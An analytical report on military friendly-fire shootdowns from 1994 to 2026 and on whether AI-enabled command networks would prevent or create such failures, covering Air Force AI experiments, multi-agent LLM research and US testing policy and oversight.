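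In this case communication between units worked, but it spread the error. That complicates the lesson of 1994, when almost any exchange between the right two people might have saved the helicopters. Communication helps only if somebody in the conversation has better information. Newdick mentions no broken part but doesn't say whether the jet answered an IFF query, so the case is weak evidence for or against an equipment failure.

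### The *Gettysburg*

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more missiles.

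They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the ship's systems showed the two jets as "unknown". Two systems should have corrected the mistake, but neither was reliable. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF had several intermittent faults, and its display sometimes showed outdated information. The people on watch did not know that the IFF wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had also been operating with reduced radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land.

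Some of the trouble came from software. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with how the IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the system that connects a warship's sensors and weapons. Although a fault in how two programs exchange data could count as an interaction failure, IFF and network equipment that repeatedly stops working is defective by any definition.

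The conditions around these faults look much more like those of 1994. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defense for the carrier group, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. The air defense briefing did not reach every unit involved. A member of the group's staff said of their joint training, "We never got the chance to say 'that does not work'", a chance that an integrated test would have given them.

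Someone in the air radioed the ships, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second launch followed within about a minute of the first, so an order would have had to come almost at once to prevent it.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), leaves out the equipment. It gives three causes: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken decision. Anyone who read only this summary would think the case closely matched the 1994 shootdown. In the official summary of that shootdown, the defense secretary made the opposite error by listing an IFF failure that investigators had not established.

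Despite the faults, the Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, while accepting that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited what he understood. They also found culpability "up and down" the chain of command, according to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman’s Deployment Citing Human Errors*. The vice admiral commanding the fleet wrote that he had failed to assess the group's total risk. The Navy removed the captain from command about a month after the shootdown.

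### The losses of 2026

On 2 March 2026, the day Newdick wrote his survey, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. Its statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that all six crew members ejected safely and that the cause was under investigation. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses. Neither the statement nor the count explains what the Kuwaitis knew or what their equipment showed.

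Newdick thought the loss looked "eerily similar" to the two Patriot shootdowns. But according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, unnamed officials soon told reporters that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. If they were right, no ground battery was responsible and the resemblance is much weaker. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the Kuwaiti pilot was reportedly responding to Iranian drones. He may therefore have expected to meet enemies, as the F-15 pilots did in 1994, but that is speculation.

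Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. Neither of the 2026 incidents is yet evidence for or against a pattern.

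### What recurs

| Loss | What the equipment reported | What the people who fired believed | Which links failed | Defective component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | One brief friendly reply on an F-15, but steady friendly replies on the AWACS | Friendly aircraft were not in the area, and the helicopters were Iraqi | Army schedules to F-15 pilots, AWACS warnings to fighters, and radio between helicopters and fighters | None that explains the loss, though an IFF fault remains possible |
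| Tornado, 2003 | A missile, with no IFF reply | A missile was attacking the battery | Data link between battery and battalion | Probably the Tornado's IFF |
| F/A-18C, 2003 | A missile, at two batteries | A missile was attacking US forces | None reported; working links spread the error | None reported |
| F/A-18F, 2024 | Two unknown aircraft, with unreliable IFF and Link 16 | All friendly aircraft had landed, and the jets were missiles | Link 16, and planning between cruiser and carrier | IFF, Link 16 and software |
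| F-15Es, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The most obvious similarity is that the people who fired lacked information that someone else on their side had. This is true of almost any mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft, because at least its own crew knows whose it is. Finding such a gap after an accident is therefore weak evidence for any particular theory.

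In three of the four investigated losses, people relied on a safeguard without knowing that it had stopped working. The Black Hawk pilots apparently thought the AWACS crew was following them. The Tornado crew thought their transponder was working, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew thought the same of IFF and Link 16. This suggests that, whether the weakness is a broken part or a bad routine, crews can reduce the risk by requiring regular confirmation that a safeguard works and treating a missing confirmation as a failure.

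The shooters had very different amounts of time to decide, which matters for blame. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and thought they were under attack, and the RAF board found no fault with them. The F-15 pilots had eight minutes and faced little threat. They also had less reason to expect an enemy than crews defending against Iraqi missiles in 2003 or Houthi missiles in 2024.

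### The engagements that nobody investigated

All of these cases were chosen because they were known accidents. The two Patriot shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. They look far worse when compared with the nine ballistic missiles, since two of these 11 targets were friendly aircraft. Neither figure includes the times a crew suspected a friendly aircraft and then correctly held fire.

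There may have been many such times. The Defense Science Board task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to appear. The same IFF, data links and operators may have prevented many mistaken shots. To learn how much a missing data link raises the risk, investigators would need to know how often batteries operated without one and harmed nobody. The evidence that safeguards can fail unnoticed is fairly strong, but we can't tell from these cases how often this happens or how often it leads to a shootdown.

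Air Force Times reports that the *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire at it. Such cases usually leave no public record, but the investigation into the cruiser included this one. If navies and air forces routinely recorded why crews held fire, they could compare these cases with the shootdowns and learn which safeguards had prevented crews from firing.

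## Would AI in the command network prevent such a failure or create new ones?

Seven minutes before the F-15 pilots fired, the AWACS began to receive IFF replies showing that the helicopters were friendly. The lead pilot had just radioed that he had a contact in the same place. In 1994 a person had to connect the two, and nobody aboard did. Within seconds, software can now transcribe a radio call, work out the position it describes and check that position against every friendly reply nearby.

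Armed forces are building AI into their command networks, where it identifies objects, combines data or recommends actions to commanders. US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of one such system, Maven, to speed up its attacks in the war with Iran (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). A network like this could have closed several of the gaps that led to the deaths of the people aboard the Black Hawks, if someone had connected it to the Army's information.

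### How AI could have saved the Black Hawks

The joint operations center had the helicopters' times and destinations the night before the flight, but the Air Tasking Order listed their times only "as required". Software with access to both could have flagged the difference and added the flight to the F-15 pilots' flowsheet. Language models are suited to this because they can read reports that follow no fixed format. The same software could have compared the two versions of the order and found that the Army's version lacked the second Mode I code.

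When the Black Hawk pilots gave their destination as "Lima", a program with a copy of the code card could have looked it up and drawn the route to Irbil on the enroute controller's screen. He would then have known that the helicopters were going deep into the no-fly zone.

Software could also have kept track of where the helicopters might be after the AWACS lost them at about 11:12. The lead pilot reported his contact at 11:22. A helicopter flying at 130 knots covers about 22 nautical miles in ten minutes, so the Black Hawks had to be within roughly that distance of their last known position. The screen could have shown a circle of possible positions instead of a single guess or nothing. The contact would have been inside that circle, flying as low and as slowly as a helicopter.

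The circle would need a size limit, because after an hour without a signal its radius would be 130 nautical miles. It would then cover most of the no-fly zone, and nearly every contact would set off a warning. But the Black Hawks had been out of sight for only ten minutes.

AI would have been most valuable for warning any pilot who was targeting a possible friend. The rules of engagement required a positive identification, so a good reason for doubt should have been enough to hold fire, even without proof that the helicopters were friendly. Pilots learn to ignore warnings that are usually false, but these would usually have been right. Eflein noted that Iraqi helicopters had not entered the area since the flight ban began, so any helicopter the fighters met there was likely to be friendly.

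This is a strong case for AI. Several of these functions might have prevented the shootdown on their own, and none of them requires software to recognize a Black Hawk from a picture.

### What the Air Force's experiments have found

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI tools for battle managers, whose work resembles that of the AWACS controllers. The tests are a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and an Air Force team build the tools, and military crews try them in simulated operations.

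In the second experiment, that summer, the tools had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. They produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human teams produced three in 16 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. That is about 400 times faster per plan, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that 70% of the AI's plans were valid and that one adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

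The third experiment, in September 2025, set harder problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of human teams' plans. The human teams took about 19 minutes.

That comparison favors the software because it measures the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also reports that most of the people had trained for air operations and were working outside their experience. The winning tool's developers had also put all of its data into a form it could use. None of the tools was ready for operations.

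In the experiment, the people and the software got the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents, and under pressure the people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. "The computer does not forget," said Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program. In 1994, a reliable memory would have helped the AWACS crew, who had talked to the helicopters half an hour before the fighters met them, but not the F-15 pilots, who had never heard about the flight.

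The published accounts describe no test in which software had to stop an attack on a friendly aircraft. The closest test was a larger experiment in May 2026 that linked three tools from different teams. The first identified objects, the second matched forces to them, and the third proposed plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain who said his team could finish five or six tasks in the time it used to take to finish one, but gives no error rates.

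### From a missing schedule to missing data

Software that could have closed the gaps of 1994 could also create new versions of them. Snook and Leveson wrote about the shootdown before these tools existed, and the recent experiments involved other tasks, so the links between their accounts and the experiments are inferences based on how each failure worked.

Suppose one program is designed to list every friendly flight in its data, but nobody has connected it to the Army's schedule. It lists every flight in the Air Force's orders and scores 100% on its test. A second program summarizes the list for pilots and reports that no friendly aircraft will enter the area before them. A third is designed to warn pilots when a listed aircraft is near their target, and it gives no warning. All three programs have met their specifications, but the pilots know no more than they did in 1994, and they may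 be more confident because three programs have given them the same answer.

The mistake is treating "no flights listed" as "no flights". Something similar happened when the Air Force condensed the Air Tasking Order into flowsheets and left out the vague line about helicopters. An AI program instructed to keep only what pilots can use might well leave out the same line.

The second DASH experiment produced a real but less dangerous example. A general told The War Zone that the AI had proposed plans unsuited to the weather, such as using an infrared-guided weapon under cloud. The simulations in the series did not fully include weather, and in the third experiment staff had to announce its effects themselves. The AI may therefore have chosen reasonably from incomplete data, although the general did not say whether it lacked weather data or failed to use it.

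Other research suggests that access to the right information matters more than the number of AI programs checking it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents (language models that discuss a problem by exchanging messages). On two sets of questions whose answers required several facts, letting the agents look up evidence cut their failure rate from 75% to 36%. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

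### From a dropped symbol to a bad track

Suppose tracking software is specified to estimate an aircraft's position for eight minutes after its signal disappears and then delete the track, so that old guesses don't mislead anyone. The Black Hawks' signals disappear at 11:12, and the software deletes their track at 11:20. When the lead pilot reports a contact at 11:22, a warning program searches for friendly tracks nearby and correctly finds none. In 1994, the AWACS crew dropped the helicopters' symbol for much the same reason the software deletes their track.

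Keeping the track can be just as dangerous if the software understates the uncertainty in its position. Suppose the tracker assumes straight flight and places the helicopters within three nautical miles of a certain point. In tests, 95% of aircraft were within the predicted area, but most of those were jets, so the tracker could still be wrong almost every time about helicopters in mountains. The Black Hawks have followed a winding valley and are now eight miles from the point. The warning program searches only within three miles, as its specification requires, and treats their radar contact as something else.

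A track shown with high confidence in the wrong place is in one respect worse than a blank screen. Operators would think they knew where the friendly helicopters were, so they would be more likely to take a contact anywhere else for an enemy.

A puzzle experiment shows how a false position can go uncorrected even when a second AI checks it. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of an AI model different parts of the information on a street map. One copy mixed up the rows and columns and reported walls where there were none. The other corrected some of the coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the two agreed on a route around obstacles that didn't exist. This is a single example without a moving aircraft, and Henley's account of the third DASH experiment doesn't mention lost contacts, so the evidence for an AI counterpart to this failure is thin.

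### From "hits there" to a true but incomplete answer

The controller's "hits there" was true, but it left out the friendly IFF replies, which were what the lead pilot needed to know about.

An AI assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a pilot asks what is at a certain position, and the assistant's specification calls for short, accurate answers. The assistant reports one slow radar return at low altitude. The network also holds friendly IFF replies from that position, but the assistant leaves them out because the pilot didn't ask about them. The sensors detected the signals, the database stored them, and the assistant answered the question correctly.

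Sun and colleagues tested 11 AI models on 32 kinds of puzzle to measure how much is lost when the facts are divided like this. Two copies of a model, each with half of the facts, scored on average 28% lower than one copy with all of them. A single copy that received the two halves separately and had to combine them kept 93% to 99% of its full score, so most of the loss came from the conversation between the two copies.

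In one logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues, and neither ever asked the other for a specific fact. They got one of 12 answers right. When instructed to name the source of each claim, ask the partner a question, combine both sets of facts and recheck the answer, the models recovered only about 38% of the average loss. Such instructions are easy to add, and they resemble the stricter radio procedures that might have helped in 1994.

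Better models lost much less. GPT-5 scored about 99% alone and 93% as a pair, and much stronger models have come out since, so the loss on puzzles like these may now be small. The high failure rates in older studies are also a poor guide to current systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that seven systems of cooperating agents failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Its explanation, which has held up better than those rates, traced the failures to how people had designed the systems, agents working at cross-purposes and weak checking, as well as the limits of the models.

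A harder test, the "hidden profile" task, is closer to what happened over Iraq. In this task, the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that individual members hold. In 1994 the shared documents suggested that no friendly aircraft were in the area, while the enroute controller and the joint operations center separately held facts that pointed the other way.

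Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) turned this idea into HiddenBench, a test for AI agents, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. As a rough guide, a task is suitable if agents solve it at least 80% of the time with all the facts, but no more than 20% with only their own share. According to a summary in *Consilience* (2026) of results for 65 tasks and 15 models, groups that together had enough information still agreed on wrong answers, and stronger models were not reliably better at pooling their information.

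This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that the loss shrinks as models improve, but the difference may be due to the tasks. In most of Sun's puzzles, an agent can see that something is missing, such as half of a map. In a hidden profile, each agent already has a plausible answer and little reason to ask for more. The F-15 pilots were in that position, so the HiddenBench result is more worrying for a command network, although it too comes from older models.

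### From incompatible radios to incompatible versions

The Army's and Air Force's radios each worked, but the services had not upgraded them together. AI tools from different companies could become incompatible in the same way, and the mismatch would be harder to notice because the tools would still exchange messages.

Suppose one company's program scores every contact from 0 to 1 according to how likely it is to be hostile, and another company's program recommends an attack whenever the score is at least 0.9. The first company then releases a new version. The table gives invented results for both versions on the same 1,000 contacts, 900 of them friendly.

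| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts identified correctly | 940 | 960 |
| Contacts with a score of at least 0.9 | 60 | 95 |
| Friendly aircraft among those | 1 | 10 |

The new version of the first program is more accurate, so it passes its test. The second program is unchanged and still meets its specification. But because the new version gives high scores more readily, the two programs together now recommend attacks on ten friendly aircraft instead of one. Neither company would find this by testing its own product for accuracy.

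The Air Force has built a program called an orchestrator to connect different companies' tools. According to DefenseScoop, it passes data between them along with "ontologies", which are shared definitions of what the data describe. This should prevent the most obvious mismatches, such as two tools using the same label for different things. But it would not necessarily reveal that a score of 0.9 has become less trustworthy.

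Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the organizers of a DASH experiment in July 2026 changed the rules of engagement while the simulation was running. That is a promising way to test whether a change reaches every tool, but the article gives no accuracy figures.

U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the software tested in May as "directly translatable" to the Navy, Marine Corps and Army. Common software could remove the kind of mismatch that kept Black Hawk crews from hearing F-15 pilots. But the Army and Air Force also shared an Air Tasking Order in 1994, and the Army's copy lacked a code. Every service would need the same version of the software and the same data.

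### Would the people using it notice?

Military officials usually answer these worries by promising that a person will make the final decision. Kahn and colleagues tested how well people make such decisions. They asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with ten seconds or less for each. The cadets then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answers. They were told the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst.

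When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, according to the study's statistical model. The rate for 702 civilians of similar age and education was 18%. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the civilians had taken the test three years earlier and knew less about AI.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44% of trials. But its count of 516 trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design should have produced (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524), so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch. If so, the 44% figure is a poor measure of how often cadets dismissed a correct warning.

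Dismissing correct information can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. The lead F-15 pilot in 1994 got a reply indicating a friendly aircraft and attributed it to an anomaly. A pilot sure he had found two Hinds might have dismissed an AI's warning too.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing was good, but every program in the four hypothetical failures above would have passed a test of its own performance and could also have been described as extensively tested.

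The experiment did not test the situation closest to 1994, in which people do nothing because no warning comes. The F-15 pilots took the AWACS crew's silence as a sign that no friendly aircraft were near. People could trust silence from software even more if the software had usually been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more overreliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

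Faster work could add to the problem. If a crew completes five or six tasks in an hour instead of one, it has about ten minutes for each. Crew members may use that time better because the software has done the routine work, but they have less time to consider what the software left out.

### Where the comparison with 1994 breaks down

A well-designed AI network could record every input, message and software version, so testers could run the same encounter thousands of times while changing one detail, such as whether the Army's schedule arrived. Investigators could not replay the morning of 14 April this way, because nobody could put the same crews back in the same state of mind. Sun and colleagues ran 17,600 conversations between copies of the same model, far more trials than any air force could fly.

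Corrections would also spread faster, because engineers can fix a program once and send the new version to every unit. In 1994, instructors had to teach each new AWACS crew separately.

However, a mistake can spread just as fast. One AWACS crew's errors affected the aircraft under its control that day, and the next crew might have asked a better question. If every unit uses the same model, all of them may misjudge the same unusual helicopter.

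This also makes a second opinion less valuable. Copies of one model don't fail independently, just as a single unscheduled flight could weaken the safeguards of 1994 together. If three copies always made the same mistakes, checking with all three would be no safer than checking with one. In practice it is probably somewhat safer, since the copies may receive different data or give different answers to the same question.

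Pitre and colleagues found some evidence of such shared blind spots. Teams of agents that all used the same model had fewer problems communicating than mixed teams, but more trouble recovering from mistakes. Even among successful discussions, 91% contained at least one mistake. The biggest difference between failed and successful discussions was how often the agents held on to a wrong view of the problem, which happened in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones. Most of the models were small, so these percentages may not apply to the best current models.

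Mixing models is an obvious remedy, but it can lower performance. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% when paired with a copy of itself and 73% when paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano. They did not test two different strong models together, which would be a more useful comparison for a command network.

Two very different models can make the same mistake if they depend on the same incomplete schedule. A better check would use a separate source of information, such as a radio call to the helicopter crew or to the base that sent them.

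## How should AI-enabled command networks be tested, and how are they tested now?

Programs that each pass their own tests can still mislead a pilot when they work together, so testing has to cover the whole network, including the people who rely on it. The 1994 shootdown suggests seven requirements for such a test.

| Requirement | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Include every service and crew that will share the network | The AWACS crew's simulator session had no Black Hawks on its list of friendly aircraft |
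| Use the real orders and the current software versions | Nobody noticed that the Army's copy of the Air Tasking Order lacked a code |
| Vary the crews' experience | An AWACS crew on its first day together had to deal with an unusual helicopter flight |
| Remove or delay information | Nobody had seen what fighter pilots would do without the helicopters' times |
| Check each person's picture of the airspace against the others' and against the truth | The key people held incompatible beliefs about where the helicopters were |
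| Repeat the test after any change that others depend on | The air staff introduced a second Mode I code, and the Army crews never heard about it |
| After deployment, compare what crews do with the written procedure | Controllers did not hand the helicopters over to the zone controller |

A test of people's pictures of the airspace needs to measure both how closely those pictures agree and how accurate they are. The two F-15 pilots agreed that no friendly aircraft were nearby, and in 2003 two Patriot batteries both identified a Navy jet as a missile. Both groups were wrong, but they would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only agreement.

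Testers also have to distinguish between "unknown" and "nothing there". A controller who knows he has lost track of a helicopter can warn the fighters about it, but one who thinks it has landed will not. Tests should therefore penalize an answer of "unknown" much less than a confident mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose an Army helicopter is carrying wounded soldiers across an area that Air Force fighters are about to patrol, and an enemy helicopter of about the same size is flying nearby. Three AI programs link the two services. One compiles a list of friendly flights, and another estimates where an aircraft is while it is out of sight. The third, the adviser, uses the list and the estimates to tell a controller whether an unidentified contact looks hostile. In every run of the test, the fighters find one of the two helicopters on their radar, and the controller has to help them decide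 which it is.

| Run | Army flight plan | Army helicopter's signal | Software | Controller | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | Continuous | Versions match | Experienced | Friendly |
| 2 | On time | Lost for ten minutes | Adviser is newer | New | Hostile |
| 3 | 20 minutes late | Continuous | Versions match | New | Hostile |
| 4 | 20 minutes late | Lost for ten minutes | Adviser is newer | Experienced | Friendly |
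| 5 | Missing | Continuous | Adviser is newer | Experienced | Hostile |
| 6 | Missing | Lost for ten minutes | Versions match | New | Friendly |
| 7 | Missing | Lost for ten minutes | Adviser is newer | New | Friendly |

These five conditions can combine in 48 ways, but the first six runs include every possible pair. Engineers call this combinatorial testing, and it is efficient because two conditions together are often enough to cause a fault.

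The first six runs leave out the combination most like 14 April 1994, in which everything is unfavorable at once and the contact is friendly. Testers can find such combinations by working back from the harm. For run 7, they ask what would have to go wrong for a pilot to fire at the Army helicopter, and then make all of it go wrong in the same run.

Each run needs a different crew and should come in the middle of an ordinary training day, since a crew that has been fooled once by a missing helicopter will look for it next time. Seven crews are far too few to estimate how often a shootdown would happen, but testers can replay each run thousands of times with the software alone to estimate this. They have to change the route, terrain and timing each time, because they could learn little more from 3,000 replays of the same flight than from one.

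| Measure | Needed to pass |
|---|---|
| What the flight list shows when the Army's plan is missing | A notice that the Army's flights have not arrived, never a list that looks complete |
| Where each person who can start or stop an attack thinks the Army helicopter is | Within five nautical miles of its true position, or "unknown" |
| Time from the first friendly signal anywhere in the network to a warning in the cockpit | No more than 30 seconds |
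| The adviser's recommendations to attack the Army helicopter | None with a crew, and none in 3,000 software-only replays of each run |
| Correct identification of the enemy helicopter | In every crewed run, and in at least 90% of software-only replays |

The network passes only if it meets the limit for every relevant measure in all seven runs. These limits are invented. If 3,000 varied replays produced no bad recommendations, the rule of three would put the rate of bad recommendations below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only for encounters like those simulated.

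The runs can also help locate a fault. Runs 6 and 7 differ only in their software versions, so if the software-only replays go well in run 6 and badly in run 7, the version mismatch is the cause.

### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the operational testing of AI, which means testing it in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. As written, the rules go well beyond component tests. Testers must evaluate how an AI model interacts with other components, with "the human-machine team" and with the system as a whole. If a system contains several models, they must consider the combined results. They must also withhold some test data from the developers and check whether users notice when the software behaves unexpectedly.

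But the manual excludes generative AI until testing procedures for it mature. It therefore does not cover language models, which could have read the free-form schedules the Army used in 1994. The manual also deals with one "system" at a time. In 1994 the schedule was lost between two services, and today one could be lost between two systems that different offices had bought. Testers could define the system broadly enough to include both, but the manual contains no instruction to do so.

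The manual requires a plan for detecting changes in the software, its data and its surroundings after deployment, and for deciding which changes call for new tests. It has no comparable requirement to check whether crews still work the way they did during the test. The required monitoring would not have detected an AWACS crew that kept helicopters on the wrong controller's list.

The main evidence on current testing is DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). DOT&E, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks the services' tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. It judged testing adequate for 16 of the 26 systems it evaluated, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. In some cases the services tested a different version from the one troops would get. In others, a service put a system into use before any operational test. The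 26 systems were of many kinds, so these figures are only a rough guide to the testing of AI systems.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, supports a program now under way to link test ranges. But in March 2026 it was still asking for "operationally representative command and control networks" to test how sensors and weapons work together across services and levels of secrecy. A test like the one above would need such a network.

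The department's general testing rules have similar weaknesses. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for changing them, such as involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and seeking user feedback throughout. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five. A more basic problem for AI, according to the think tank CNAS (2025), is that technical scores for a module or system may not match its performance in operations.

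### The cuts at the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that got in the way of fielding the best weapons quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year.

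The office has recovered a little. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The land warfare group had five posts, down from 19 before the cuts, while the cyber group was almost back to its old size.

Much of the lost expertise was relevant to AI-enabled networks. Defense News reported that the office abolished two directorates, one for "net-centric", space and missile defense systems and one whose work included emerging technologies. The office also set up new cyber and space units, and other staff may have taken over some of the work. But remaining staff told GAO that they were responsible for more programs than before, often outside their fields.

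The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 in a year. That drop overstates the effect of the cuts, because some programs had finished testing, ended or merged with others. GAO concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify any such weapon, but a year may be too short for one to come to light.

The office had trouble keeping up with AI even before the cuts. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and other emerging technologies.

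This has since become harder for outsiders to follow. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed its annual reports from its public website, according to a letter from two members of Congress that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. They also wrote that the department had not carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations. The reports were removed for fear that enemies could use AI to exploit them, according to 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026). That fear is reasonable, since the reports describe weaknesses in American weapons. But they also let Congress, allies and researchers check whether a system had been tested properly. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has put copies of the old reports online.

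### The Army's new command network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is one of the closest projects to the kind of network discussed here. It is replacing the Army's separate computer systems for artillery, logistics, airspace and other functions. It combines more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), and shows the locations of friendly forces on soldiers' tablets in real time.

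In an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, warned that the Army should treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk" (BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, 2025). The Sunday Guardian quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorized user could open any application or data, and the system kept no log of what users did. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

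The Army's chief information officer replied that the service and the developer had worked through the vulnerabilities and reduced them (Collins, 2025). The Reuters article *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reported that Anduril, the company leading the prototype, said the memo described an outdated version. Both replies are plausible for an early prototype, but neither is independent evidence that the problems were gone.

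The dispute was about security, and the memo is not evidence that the parts of NGC2 worked badly together. But the missing log also mattered for safety, because without a record of what each user saw, testers cannot work out who knew about a friendly unit. Investigators had the same difficulty with the 1994 AWACS tapes.

The Army has since tested NGC2 with whole units in the field. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) lists monthly events with the 4th Infantry Division from August 2025 to March 2026, and a larger one in May. In July the division used the network for days in a simulated battle at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, against a dedicated opposing force, with tanks and snipers firing blanks. These were fully integrated tests, with real soldiers, difficult terrain and current software.

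The tests were less demanding about missing information. According to GAO, Army evaluators reported after an event in January and February 2026 that the communications links had worked well but had not been "stressed to the fullest capacity". The Army had yet to test how the shared data would hold up when connections failed. Axios reported that in July some soldiers lost access to parts of the network, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Such maps can be a useful second source only if soldiers keep them up to date.

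On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force. The division's commander called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). None of these accounts gives figures for how often different users' pictures matched, or describes a run in which a friendly unit was missing from the data. The Army may have done both without publishing the results. DOT&E's annual report has no chapter on NGC2, but the year it covers ended when the prototype was only a few months old.

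The network has kept changing since the test. In October the Army hired nine companies to build more applications, in contracts worth $93.6 million (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Units are also changing over at different times. In September, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps was the first to replace an older network with NGC2 under the new process. GAO writes that the Army hopes to finish equipping all 11 divisions and four corps by the end of 2032. The Army has no detailed schedule for doing so.

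For about six years, then, units with the new network will fight beside units without it. Two divisions have also tried prototypes from different companies, although the Army now wants a common data layer. A similar mix of old and new radios helped cut the Black Hawks off from the fighters in 1994. The most useful next test might therefore be to put an NGC2 division beside a unit that still has the old equipment and check what each knows about the other.

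### Testing with allies

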